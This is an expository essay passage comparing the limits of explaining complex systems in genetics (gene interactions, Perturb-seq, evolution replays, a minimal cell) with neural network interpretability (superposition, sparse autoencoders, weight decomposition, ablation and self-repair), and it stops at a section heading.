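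Kuzmin and colleagues found 3,196 negative three-way interactions. About two-thirds of these strengthened an existing interaction between two of the genes, and the rest were new. Among the combinations tested, three-way interactions were about a third as common as two-way ones and about 25% weaker. But there are 2,000 times as many triples as pairs, so they estimate that yeast has on the order of 100 million negative three-way interactions, at least 100 times the number of two-way ones.

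These counts have a substantial margin of error. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated a false positive rate of about 20% and a false negative rate of about 40%, based on detailed checks of one pair of genes. The counts also depend on how much growth researchers expect if the mutations don't interact. If two mutations each halve growth, multiplying their effects predicts 25% of normal growth for the double mutant, while adding the losses predicts none. A double mutant that grows at 10% of the normal rate is therefore worse than the first rule predicts but better than the second predicts. For triple mutants, even formulas that start from multiplication can disagree, which is why *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* reanalyses the yeast data.

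The functional map changed much less than the list of interactions. Kuzmin and colleagues found broadly the same modules, although the three-way interactions linked more distant processes than the two-way ones did. A hundredfold increase in the number of effects therefore makes an exact explanation longer, but it doesn't have to make a coarse one a hundred times longer. Nobody can test all 36 billion triples with current methods.

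Geneticists have also looked for such interactions in animals. Byrne, Weirauch and colleagues (2007), in *A global analysis of genetic interactions in Caenorhabditis elegans*, combined 11 mutations in a small worm's signalling pathways with the suppression of hundreds of other genes and searched for combinations that slowed growth. They tested only a tiny fraction of the worm's gene pairs, so being able to manipulate an organism's genes doesn't guarantee that researchers can test every combination.

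### Silencing genes in human cells

In a method called Perturb-seq, researchers grow human cells in a dish, suppress one gene in each cell and measure the expression of thousands of others. They can distinguish genes that affect growth for different reasons more easily with thousands of measurements per cell than with a single one, such as the size of a yeast colony.

In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) targeted all 9,866 genes that a human leukaemia cell line expresses, using more than 2.5 million cells. Suppressing a gene detectably changed the overall pattern of expression in about 31% of cases, compared with 2% for harmless controls. The 31% is probably an underestimate, because the method didn't suppress every gene strongly. In 771 cases, expression changed although growth hardly did, so measuring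 only growth would have missed the effect.

Replogle and colleagues sorted the 1,973 genes with the strongest effects into 64 clusters by the similarity of those effects. Many clusters matched familiar functions such as protein production and cell division. They also chose ten little-studied genes whose effects resembled those of genes needed to make ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. For nine of the ten, suppressing the gene disrupted ribosome production.

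The clusters also split the Integrator complex, which biologists had considered a single unit, into several groups of parts. The researchers had expected that suppressing any of its 14 known core parts would have similar effects. One group included *C7orf26*, a gene with no known function. Further experiments showed that its protein binds to the other members of the group, so the complex has a part that earlier structural studies had missed.

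The results depended heavily on the type of cell. The effects of suppressing a gene had a median correlation of 0.50 between two experiments in the same leukaemia line, measured after different numbers of days, but only 0.23 between the leukaemia line and a line derived from the retina. A full account of the leukaemia cells would therefore describe the retinal cells poorly, and the body has many other cell types.

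Even in one type of cell, a list of effects does not show which genes act directly on which others. If suppressing gene A changes the expression of gene B, A may act on B directly or through a long chain of other genes. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* makes this point about Perturb-seq and uses a mathematical model to infer the direct links. The inferred links depend on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment.

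Ota and colleagues tried to connect the leukaemia experiments to traits in people. The leukaemia cells resemble the precursors of red blood cells, so the researchers studied three red-cell traits, mainly the average amount of haemoglobin per cell. They used human DNA data to estimate how losing one working copy of a gene changes the trait. They then used Perturb-seq data to estimate each gene's effect on *HBA1*, which encodes part of haemoglobin. A gene that increases the activity of *HBA1* should also increase the amount of haemoglobin.

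For the genes with the largest effects in people, this worked well. Of the top ten, seven had at least weak evidence of an effect on *HBA1*, and all seven effects were in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance once in 128 times. Across all 9,498 genes the relationship was highly significant (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷), but with so many genes, an ordinary test gives that p-value for a correlation of only about 0.05. Noise in both sets of estimates probably weakens the correlation, but a gene's measured effect on *HBA1* is still a poor guide to its measured effect on the trait.

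Ota and colleagues considered mapping all the links between genes extremely difficult, if not infeasible, with current data. They instead grouped genes into 60 programmes, sets of genes that tend to be active together. For each programme, they asked whether a trait is affected by the programme's own genes and whether it is affected by the genes that regulate them. Haemoglobin production and several cell-division programmes stood out for the amount of haemoglobin per cell. A programme involved in energy use stood out for variation in red blood cell size, and one that maintains precursor cells for the share of immature red cells.

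Grouping genes into programmes makes the explanation of the haemoglobin trait much shorter. An association study had found 634 separate signals for the trait, and a handful of programmes can now organise many of them into routes with a direction of effect. This explanation is incomplete, though. Some programmes at first appeared to push a trait one way while their regulators pushed it the other, and the researchers had to look at the details to make sense of the directions. Predicting the effect of a particular mutation also still requires estimates for individual genes.

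The example was also favourable, because red blood cell traits were the only ones out of 468 that clearly matched the DNA regions active in the leukaemia cells. Regulatory effects in these cells were almost unrelated to the genetics of two types of white blood cell. They did help explain a few traits less closely related to blood, including body mass index, apparently because many cell types share the same machinery for growth and division.

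Other experiments test every possible single-letter change in one gene. *Understanding genetic variants in context* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Fields and colleagues, 2024) reports that such data led to new interpretations for about 70% of the variants of uncertain significance in *TP53*, but only about 15% of those in *PTEN*. Both genes are involved in cancer, and this practical success didn't require a complete theory of the disease. But the experiments generally leave out a person's other variants, the tissue and the environment, all of which can change what a variant does.

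### Identical copies and repeated histories

Organisms with the same genes can still turn out differently. In the cross of Bloom and colleagues, measurement error and chance differences between colonies with the same DNA accounted for about 23% of the variation in the median trait. Genetically identical worms in the same conditions can also have very different lifespans. Researchers can measure a gene's typical effect by averaging over many genetically identical individuals, but they can't predict exactly what will happen to one individual from its genes alone.

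Bacteria are unusual in that researchers can copy a whole population and let it evolve again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* recounts that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life and expected a radically different result. Researchers can test this by freezing bacteria at intervals and later restarting a population from any of the samples.

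The best-known case comes from Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The populations grow on a small amount of glucose, in a liquid that also contains plenty of citrate, which they couldn't originally use as food. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes how cells in one population evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years. None of the other 11 populations had done so after 30 years.

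In 2008, Zachary Blount and colleagues reported restarting this population from samples frozen at different times. Citrate use evolved again, mainly from the later samples, which suggested that earlier mutations had made it more likely. If the ability needed only one very rare mutation, all the samples should have had about the same chance of producing it. The population's original history couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

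Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, are among those who question how much we can learn about Gould's idea from this case. Their group had earlier obtained citrate-using *E. coli* much faster by selecting for the ability directly, so the long wait may be partly due to the conditions in Lenski's flasks. The two findings are compatible, because how much a population's history matters could depend on the kind of selection.

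Repeated evolution can also be predictable in some respects and not in others. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes starving populations that often evolved in the same ways, although a mutation's usefulness frequently depended on which others came before it. Even with access to every sample, researchers can't always explain the history. Leon and colleagues note that researchers have identified the mutations that gave the bacteria their first, weak ability to use citrate and those that improved it, but don't fully know what made those mutations possible.

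### A cell with 473 genes

Biologists can try to build an organism with fewer parts instead of measuring more effects. A team that included the geneticist Craig Venter set out to remove every gene that the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* could do without. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* recounts that the team first designed a small genome from existing knowledge of the genes, but the resulting cell didn't live. The researchers then disrupted genes at random to find which ones the bacterium needed.

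Testing genes one at a time wasn't enough to show how many a cell needs, because a cell can often survive losing either of two genes but not both. About 20% of yeast genes are individually essential, but Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that a minimal genome would need more than 70% of the genes once such pairs are taken into account. If the yeast also had to grow normally, three-way interactions might bring the minimal genome close to the full set.

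The team succeeded in 2016 with a cell called JCVI-syn3.0. According to *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism*, it had 473 genes, fewer than any known natural organism that can reproduce independently. The researchers had written out the entire genome, could change any letter of it and knew that the cell needed nearly every gene. Yet they couldn't assign a specific function to 149 of the genes, almost a third, and for 79 of those they couldn't even name a broad category.

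Deleting genes from such a cell is a poor way to learn their functions, because nearly every deletion kills the cell or makes it grow very slowly, whether the gene helps to copy DNA or to move molecules through the membrane. Yeast geneticists partly avoided this problem by weakening essential genes and comparing their interactions, and Perturb-seq partly avoids it by measuring thousands of consequences. Both approaches required informative measurements as well as the ability to intervene.

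Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, suggest that biologists look for the missing functions as an engineer would, by asking what a working cell has to do. They expect some of the answers to be untidy, because evolution builds new functions out of whatever structures already exist. The list of what a cell must do could therefore be fairly short, but an account of how this particular cell does it would have to include many improvised solutions.

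Cutting a cell down to the fewest possible genes also made it less orderly. JCVI-syn3.0 took two to three hours to divide, compared with one hour for its larger predecessor, and often grew into irregular filaments. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* describes how the team changed part of the design to restore a more regular shape. The later version had 19 more genes, which made it easier to study.

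Researchers used computer analyses to propose functions for 66 of the original 149 genes of unknown function, including 24 that may encode transporters, proteins that move substances across the membrane. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* later reported that about 15% of the protein-coding genes, roughly 65 of 438, had unknown functions, and proposed molecular functions for about a quarter of those. Some proposals involve relatives of proteins that help bacteria resist viruses, and biologists still need experiments to confirm what these relatives do in a cell that lives alone in a laboratory dish.

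## Reading every weight: does it show what the parts are?

The builders of JCVI-syn3.0 could list all 473 of its genes, even though they couldn't say what 149 of them did. Geneticists who run association studies also start with a list of units, because DNA comes in separate letters and biologists can usually locate a gene's approximate boundaries before they know its function. Anyone can list a neural network's weights and neurons too, but researchers disagree about whether these are the meaningful parts. In small language models, for example, one neuron responds only to French text and can be labeled "French", but another responds to six unrelated phrases and has no obvious short label.

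A neuron can respond to unrelated things for more than one reason. Suppose a network with two neurons represents "cat" by the activations (1, 1) and "car" by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two patterns are perpendicular, so a change of coordinates can give each concept its own axis. Superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, in which case no change of coordinates can give every feature its own axis.

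### A million features in 10,000 dimensions

Researchers from Anthropic and Harvard set out the superposition hypothesis on Transformer Circuits Thread (2022), a website for interpretability research. The activations of 10,000 neurons define a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space. At most 10,000 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular, and the hypothesis relies on this. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions, its typical size is 1/√10,000, or 0.01.

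Suppose that a layer stores a million features in random directions f₁, f₂ and so on, and that its activation a is the sum of the features present in the input, each multiplied by its strength s. A later part of the network can read feature k by computing the overlap of a with fₖ:

fₖ·a = sₖ + Σ sⱼ(fⱼ·fₖ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The network needs sₖ, and the sum is interference. If 100 features are present with a strength of 1, the interference is typically √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. A cut-off at 0.5 would then catch practically every feature that is present, and on average less than one of the 999,900 absent features would pass it by accident. With 400 features present, the interference doubles to 0.2 and about 6,200 absent features pass. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once.

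Reading every weight doesn't reveal these directions. The weights describe connections between neurons, each neuron takes part in many features, and the file doesn't list the features.

Even with a complete list of features, we could not always tell which ones a layer genuinely connects. The simplest possible layer copies each feature unchanged. A table of the connection strengths from every feature to every feature would have a trillion entries. The million entries that connect a feature to itself equal 1. Nearly all the others should be 0, but because the features' directions overlap, their typical size is 0.01. More than half a million of these accidental entries are larger than 0.05, so nobody could recognise a genuine connection of that strength by its size. The layer has only 100 million weights, too few to set a trillion entries independently.

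### Interference weights and peripheral genes

A table full of small entries resembles the omnigenic picture, in which almost every active gene slightly affects the trait. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that many such entries, which they call interference weights, are "essentially noise". They trained a toy network to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them, and measured how the network's error changed when they removed one feature-to-feature connection. Removing a real connection increases the error, while removing an interference weight reduces it or leaves it about the same.

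An interference weight differs from a peripheral gene, which usually has its own function in the cell and affects the trait as a side effect. The weight has no function and exists only because the features share limited space. A closer biological comparison might be a slightly harmful mutation whose effect is too small for natural selection to remove it.

Interference weights do affect the output, however. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a network fail. An account of everything a network might do would have to include these weights, even if an account of what it has learned could leave them out. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore them for alignment, but are not fully convinced. They suggest that whether researchers can understand whole networks may depend on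 whether these weights can be ignored.

Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson looked for interference weights in an actual language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). The model has one layer and 2.9 million weights, and its parts communicate through a shared channel of 256 numbers called the residual stream. They described the model using units with clearer meanings, namely the 4,096 fragments of text it can read and write, positions in the text, and 4,096 features from a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input. Writing out every connection between these units turned the 2.9 million weights into about 331 million.

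One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes correctly by adding "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN", however, is to the fragment "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but other parts of the model normally outweigh it. The example is especially convincing because the 4,096 text fragments that have to share 256 dimensions are known units, so it doesn't depend on any method of finding features.

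The researchers also ranked the connections by how much each one affects the model's output, and found that they could remove much of the table with little effect on the model's predictions. Removing the weakest 70% of connections reduced the probability that the model gave to the correct next fragment by about 1% of its value, and removing the weakest 85% reduced it by about 7%.

But many small connections do help. In a random sample, 47.6% improved the model's predictions on average, although the measurements were too uncertain to confirm this for all of them. The researchers estimate that the best 2.4% of connections (about 8 million) provide 90% of the total benefit, and the best 13.6% (about 45 million) provide 99%. The table therefore contains both noise and a long tail of small useful effects, which look more like those of peripheral genes. Even the useful part is longer than the list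 of 2.9 million weights it was meant to explain.

Turner and colleagues attribute this to the choice of units. For example, the model might handle fragments in groups, such as word endings and word beginnings, so that one rule about groups could replace thousands of separate connections. They doubt that a better ranking of the same connections would help much.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

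Researchers usually look for better units with a sparse autoencoder. It converts an activation a into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Dz

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices E and D and the numbers b. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the sum of two penalties:

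|a − â|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features or strong ones. Raising λ shortens the description of each activation but increases the error.

The error, a − â, is analogous to missing heritability. Geneticists know only how much heritability is missing, but a researcher with an autoencoder can compute the error itself for every input and pass it through the rest of the network to see what effect it has.

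A linear formula applied to the original activation can predict about half of an autoencoder's error and more than 90% of the error's size, so the error is far from random. Larger autoencoders mostly make large errors on the same passages of text as smaller ones, which suggests that adding features won't remove all of the error. The part that the formula can't predict seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part, and new autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part do worse. It still accounts for a proportional share of the damage when researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the network. Using the outputs of autoencoders in earlier layers reduces this part of the error more than searching harder for features in the same layer does. Researchers have measured exactly where the error is and how much it matters, but they still don't have a list of the missing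 parts.

The features an autoencoder finds may also be the wrong ones. Suppose a network represents "brown" and "dog" by two perpendicular directions and handles them separately. To describe a brown dog, an autoencoder with these two features uses each at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. If it also has a "brown dog" feature pointing halfway between them, it can describe the same activation equally accurately with that feature alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.4. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the combined feature even though the network has no such part. A dictionary has room for only some of the possible combinations, and two dictionaries may include different ones.

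Feature dictionaries do differ in practice. Astral Codex Ten recounts that teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that features were often vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to God. Standard scores do not reliably detect such problems, because an autoencoder can score well even on a network with random weights, where its features may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Researchers with identical access to a network may produce different lists of features, without the broad agreement that geneticists who sequence the same genome reach on where its genes are.

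### Splitting up the weights themselves

Autoencoders describe activations, but the weights determine what the network does with them. Parameter decomposition therefore tries to divide the weights into meaningful pieces. Without further requirements, there is no unique way to do this. The number 10 can be split into 7 + 3 or 6 + 4, and a matrix of weights can be split in far more ways.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for splitting a network's weights into pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and each should be simple. For any input, the network should need as few pieces as possible, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged.

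An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used pieces that were each as large as the whole network, so a thousand pieces took up as much memory as a thousand networks. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each matrix W into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern the piece detects in its input, and each u is the pattern it adds to the output. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, describing a piece takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

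The stochastic method checks which pieces an input needs by removing random amounts of the others. Bushnaq and colleagues made this test stricter by replacing the random removals with an algorithm that searches for the most damaging combination. Suppose that, of 100 supposedly unneeded pieces, 50 each raise an output by 1 and 50 each lower it by 1. Removing all of them changes nothing, and removing each with a probability of one half typically changes the output by about 5. But the search can remove only the 50 that raise the output, which lowers it by 50 and shows that the pieces do affect the output but cancel out.

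Bushnaq and colleagues used their method on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found the pieces about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and less prone to splitting one feature into several. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several attention heads, even though a head is an obvious unit in the network's design. One pair of pieces, for example, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also understood the pieces involved in predicting emotions well enough to edit that part of the model by hand with predictable results.

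The requirement that pieces add up to the weights may be wrong for some mechanisms. Olah and colleagues imagine a network that has to double two features but has only one dimension for them. It can store one feature as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. If each doubling mechanism were a separate piece with a weight of 2, the pieces would add up to 4, but the actual weight is 2. One could treat the shared weight as a single piece, but Olah and colleagues think this becomes less natural when features only partly share weights.

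Decomposing weights is harder still in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone don't show which of the many possible decompositions the model uses. Their method decomposes the weights and finds features in the activations together, tying each piece of a weight matrix to a feature that it reads or writes. To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they gave a language model five examples of text, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, the language model was right 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

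The test shows that a decomposition can satisfy sensible mathematical requirements and still produce pieces that make no sense to a reader. It doesn't show that the older method must fail on large models, because it covered 200 pieces per method and the people who ran it had developed a competing method. There is also some encouraging evidence that different methods can find the same parts. Cao and colleagues didn't specify what their method should find, yet it recovered pieces corresponding to known steps in the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink.

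### Cammarata's case for ordinary neurons

This effort would be less necessary if neurons were good units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits using neurons directly. But even if a computation involves few neurons, those neurons could be unintelligible, so sparsity alone doesn't show whether neurons are meaningful.

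Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the title is true of most networks. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped produce the evidence for superposition that the essay rejects. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

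Cammarata attributes the apparent disorder in InceptionV1 to its design and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata added design improvements that have become standard since InceptionV1, kept the training data and model size the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. The result held across a 300-fold range of model sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while a larger network might have separate neurons for different kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron, so this is good evidence against the hypothesis, at least for this family of image networks.

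Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization". As training continues, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history connects meanings that might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Superposition, by contrast, groups things because they rarely occur together, so there would be no such history.

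The best-known confusing neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says both are V-shaped. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Such checks are essential because an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any objects. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that the common factor is manufacture in Italy. That label would be credible only if it predicted which other things activate the neuron. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a later revision of the essay accepts that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape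 as their shared feature.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit treats these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

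These percentages depend on what counts as one meaning. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If the auditor counts only strong responses, the neuron has one meaning, but a lower threshold adds several related ones. The auditor also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one meaning. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and counted only strong responses, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata doesn't think a single score should carry much weight, and argues that it matters more why a neuron has several meanings.

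In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied interpretable. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't directly comparable with the later 90%. The older figure comes from GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, in which about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error in this estimate is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference from 1.7%. Better tools and a looser standard for what counts as a meaning could both explain it, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

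According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but says several of the examples still look polysemantic, and he doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper with results for models of up to trillions of weights.

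Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, interference weights would still be a problem. The misleading connection from "IN" to "utions" runs between two fragments of text, so it doesn't matter whether the neurons in between have one meaning or several. Neurons with clear meanings would still have to pass information through a crowded channel, and someone reading the connections between them could still mistake noise for a mechanism.

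Nanda's other concern, Hindustan Times reports, is that a correct label may be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects might have an entirely different role when it fires with one for socks, perhaps as part of a dangerous plan. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and labeling each neuron doesn't explain what any of those pairs do together.

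## Switching parts off: do the measured effects add up to a mechanism?

A label for a neuron is a guess about what it does, and the most direct way to check the guess is to change the neuron and see what happens to the output. This freedom to intervene is also the biggest difference between networks and human genomes. But the effect of one part of a network often depends on the others, so measuring the effects one at a time and adding them up often doesn't give their combined effect.

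### What to put in a part's place

Later calculations in a network need a number from every earlier part, so a researcher who ablates a part has to replace its activation with something. The choice of replacement determines which question the comparison with the intact network answers:

| Method | Replacement for the part's activation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the part sends no signal? |
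| Mean ablation | The part's average over many inputs | Does it matter that the activation differs from its usual level on this input? |
| Resample ablation | The part's activation on another input, chosen at random | Does the output depend on the part's response to this particular input? |
| Activation patching | The part's activation on an input chosen to differ in one known respect | Does this part carry the difference between the two inputs? |

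Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on one input and averages 10 across inputs, and a later part of the network multiplies it by 3 and adds the result to a score. Setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) lowers the score by 27, so the neuron looks important. Setting it to its average (mean ablation) raises the score by only 3, because the neuron contributes nearly the same amount whatever the input. In this respect, the neuron is like an essential gene that is identical in everyone. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) notes that critics of zero ablation consider zero a somewhat arbitrary value, which can misrepresent what a part does in the working network.

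Patching can also go in two directions. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared them on the task from the 2022 circuit, using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. The model has to identify Mary as the person John gave the drink to. They paired each sentence with a partner that had three different names, so that no name appeared twice and nothing pointed to the answer. In one experiment, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's activation with its activation from the partner, to test whether the answer still depends on that head when everything else is working normally. In the other, they ran the model on the partner and replaced one head's activation with its activation from the original, to test how much of the answer that head can restore alone.

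### Two parts that can do the same job

Suppose that a network gives the right answer as long as either part A or part B is working. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and write Δ for the drop that follows a removal. Removing A changes nothing, so Δ(A) = 0, and removing B changes nothing either, so Δ(B) = 0. Removing both destroys the behaviour, so Δ(AB) = 1. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

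I(AB) = Δ(AB) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Here, the effect of switching off both parts minus the effects of switching off each one alone is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would accurately measure zero for each and wrongly conclude that neither part mattered.

If the network needs both parts, adding their separate effects overestimates the total instead. Performance drops by 1 whether we remove A, B, or both, so the separate drops add up to twice the real total, and the interaction, measured in the size of the drop, is −1. Yeast geneticists make a similar comparison when they delete genes in pairs. Testing every pair isn't always enough, though. If any one of three parts is sufficient, removing one or two has no effect, and performance drops only when all three are removed.

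The two directions of patching differ for the same reason. If A is one attention head and B is the rest of the network, the gap between the two results measures the interaction between A and B. In GPT-2 small, the effect of a head was measured on the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Restoring just one head, which copies the right name into the answer, raised this difference by 2.58 points in a corrupted run, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting the same head in an otherwise normal run lowered it by only 0.29 points, the 12th-largest effect.

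Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the two rankings of heads on a grammar task where the partner sentence changed one word from singular to plural. With three different names the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Small changes produce small interactions because even a curved response is nearly straight over a short distance. Researchers could therefore avoid most interactions by choosing nearly identical sentences, but they would miss part of the mechanism. When the partner sentence only swapped the two names, all four heads of a type that helps detect repeated names dropped out of the top 26.

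Interactions are not mathematically necessary. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically none in 99 of 129 small networks compiled from human-written programs. Researchers often test interpretability methods on such networks, and these tests may make ablation look more reliable than it is for trained models.

### Self-repair

The researchers who mapped the name circuit in 2022 switched off the heads that copy the right name and found that other heads, which they called backup heads, took over some of the copying. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that when they removed an attention layer from a language model, later layers partly made up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcorrected.

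Vaidvanathan and colleagues remeasured the effects of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 points when the main heads were switched off. Another lowered the score by 0.36 points with the main heads on and raised it by 0.24 with them off. But of the four backup heads that most resemble the main heads, three had about the same effect with the main heads on or off. A head can therefore look like a backup without acting as one, and we can't distinguish the two cases by testing single heads.

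Groups of heads gave stranger results. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the model's score by about 4.75 points, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. They help while the circuit works, so corrupting them lowers the score by 1.44 points. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them too raises the score by 1.08 points. No single number can describe the importance of these heads, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is working.

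### Counting the combinations

A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. At a million tests a second, a researcher could test each feature individually on one input in a second, every pair in about six days, and every triple in about 5,000 years.

Actual experiments are much slower. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a network trained on gene expression in individual cells. Switching off 120 of its features, one at a time, in up to 200 cells took 24,776 runs and 7.5 hours. Switching off the most influential feature significantly changed more than 8,000 features in later layers. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) then tested all 4,065 active features of one layer in 20 cells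 each and found about 1.4 million significant effects, which took 17.7 hours. At the same rate, testing all pairs of those features would take about four years, and testing all triples about 5,600 years.

These counts exaggerate the problem for any one input. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so only the active ones need testing. If 100 of a million features are active, they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and testing them all would take a fraction of a second at a million tests a second. But there are about 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes among 100 features, and other inputs activate different sets of features.

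The higher combinations would matter little if the interactions were small. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) checked this by comparing the total effect of changing many components together with the sum of their separate effects. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the gap was larger than measurement error could explain. The median lower bound on the gap was 72.5% of the total effect, so the interactions were large. These were models of cells, but the experiments on GPT-2 show that language models can have large interactions too.

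Kendiukhov's exhaustive study of Geneformer also examined small groups of related features. Removing two together had on average 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three together had 59%. A logical gate that needs several features at once would also produce a shortfall, because removing any one input already shuts it and removing the others adds nothing. Kendiukhov calls the shortfall redundancy and concludes that the model has no such gates, but the measurements don't rule them out. True backups would make the joint effect larger than the sum. This happened in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, so the experiment found little sign of hidden backups, although it covered just eight groups of three.

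In the systematic evaluation, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched known links between genes and the genes they regulate, then tested how well the model predicted the results of gene-silencing experiments with some heads removed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the intact model scored 0.704. Surprisingly, removing the top 50 heads did not significantly lower the score (0.701), while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly but significantly, to 0.697. The model may store the relevant information in many places, or it may not use those heads for this task. The task is also a weak test of how well the model represents gene regulation, because ranking genes by how much their expression varies scores 0.88.

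### States that no input produces

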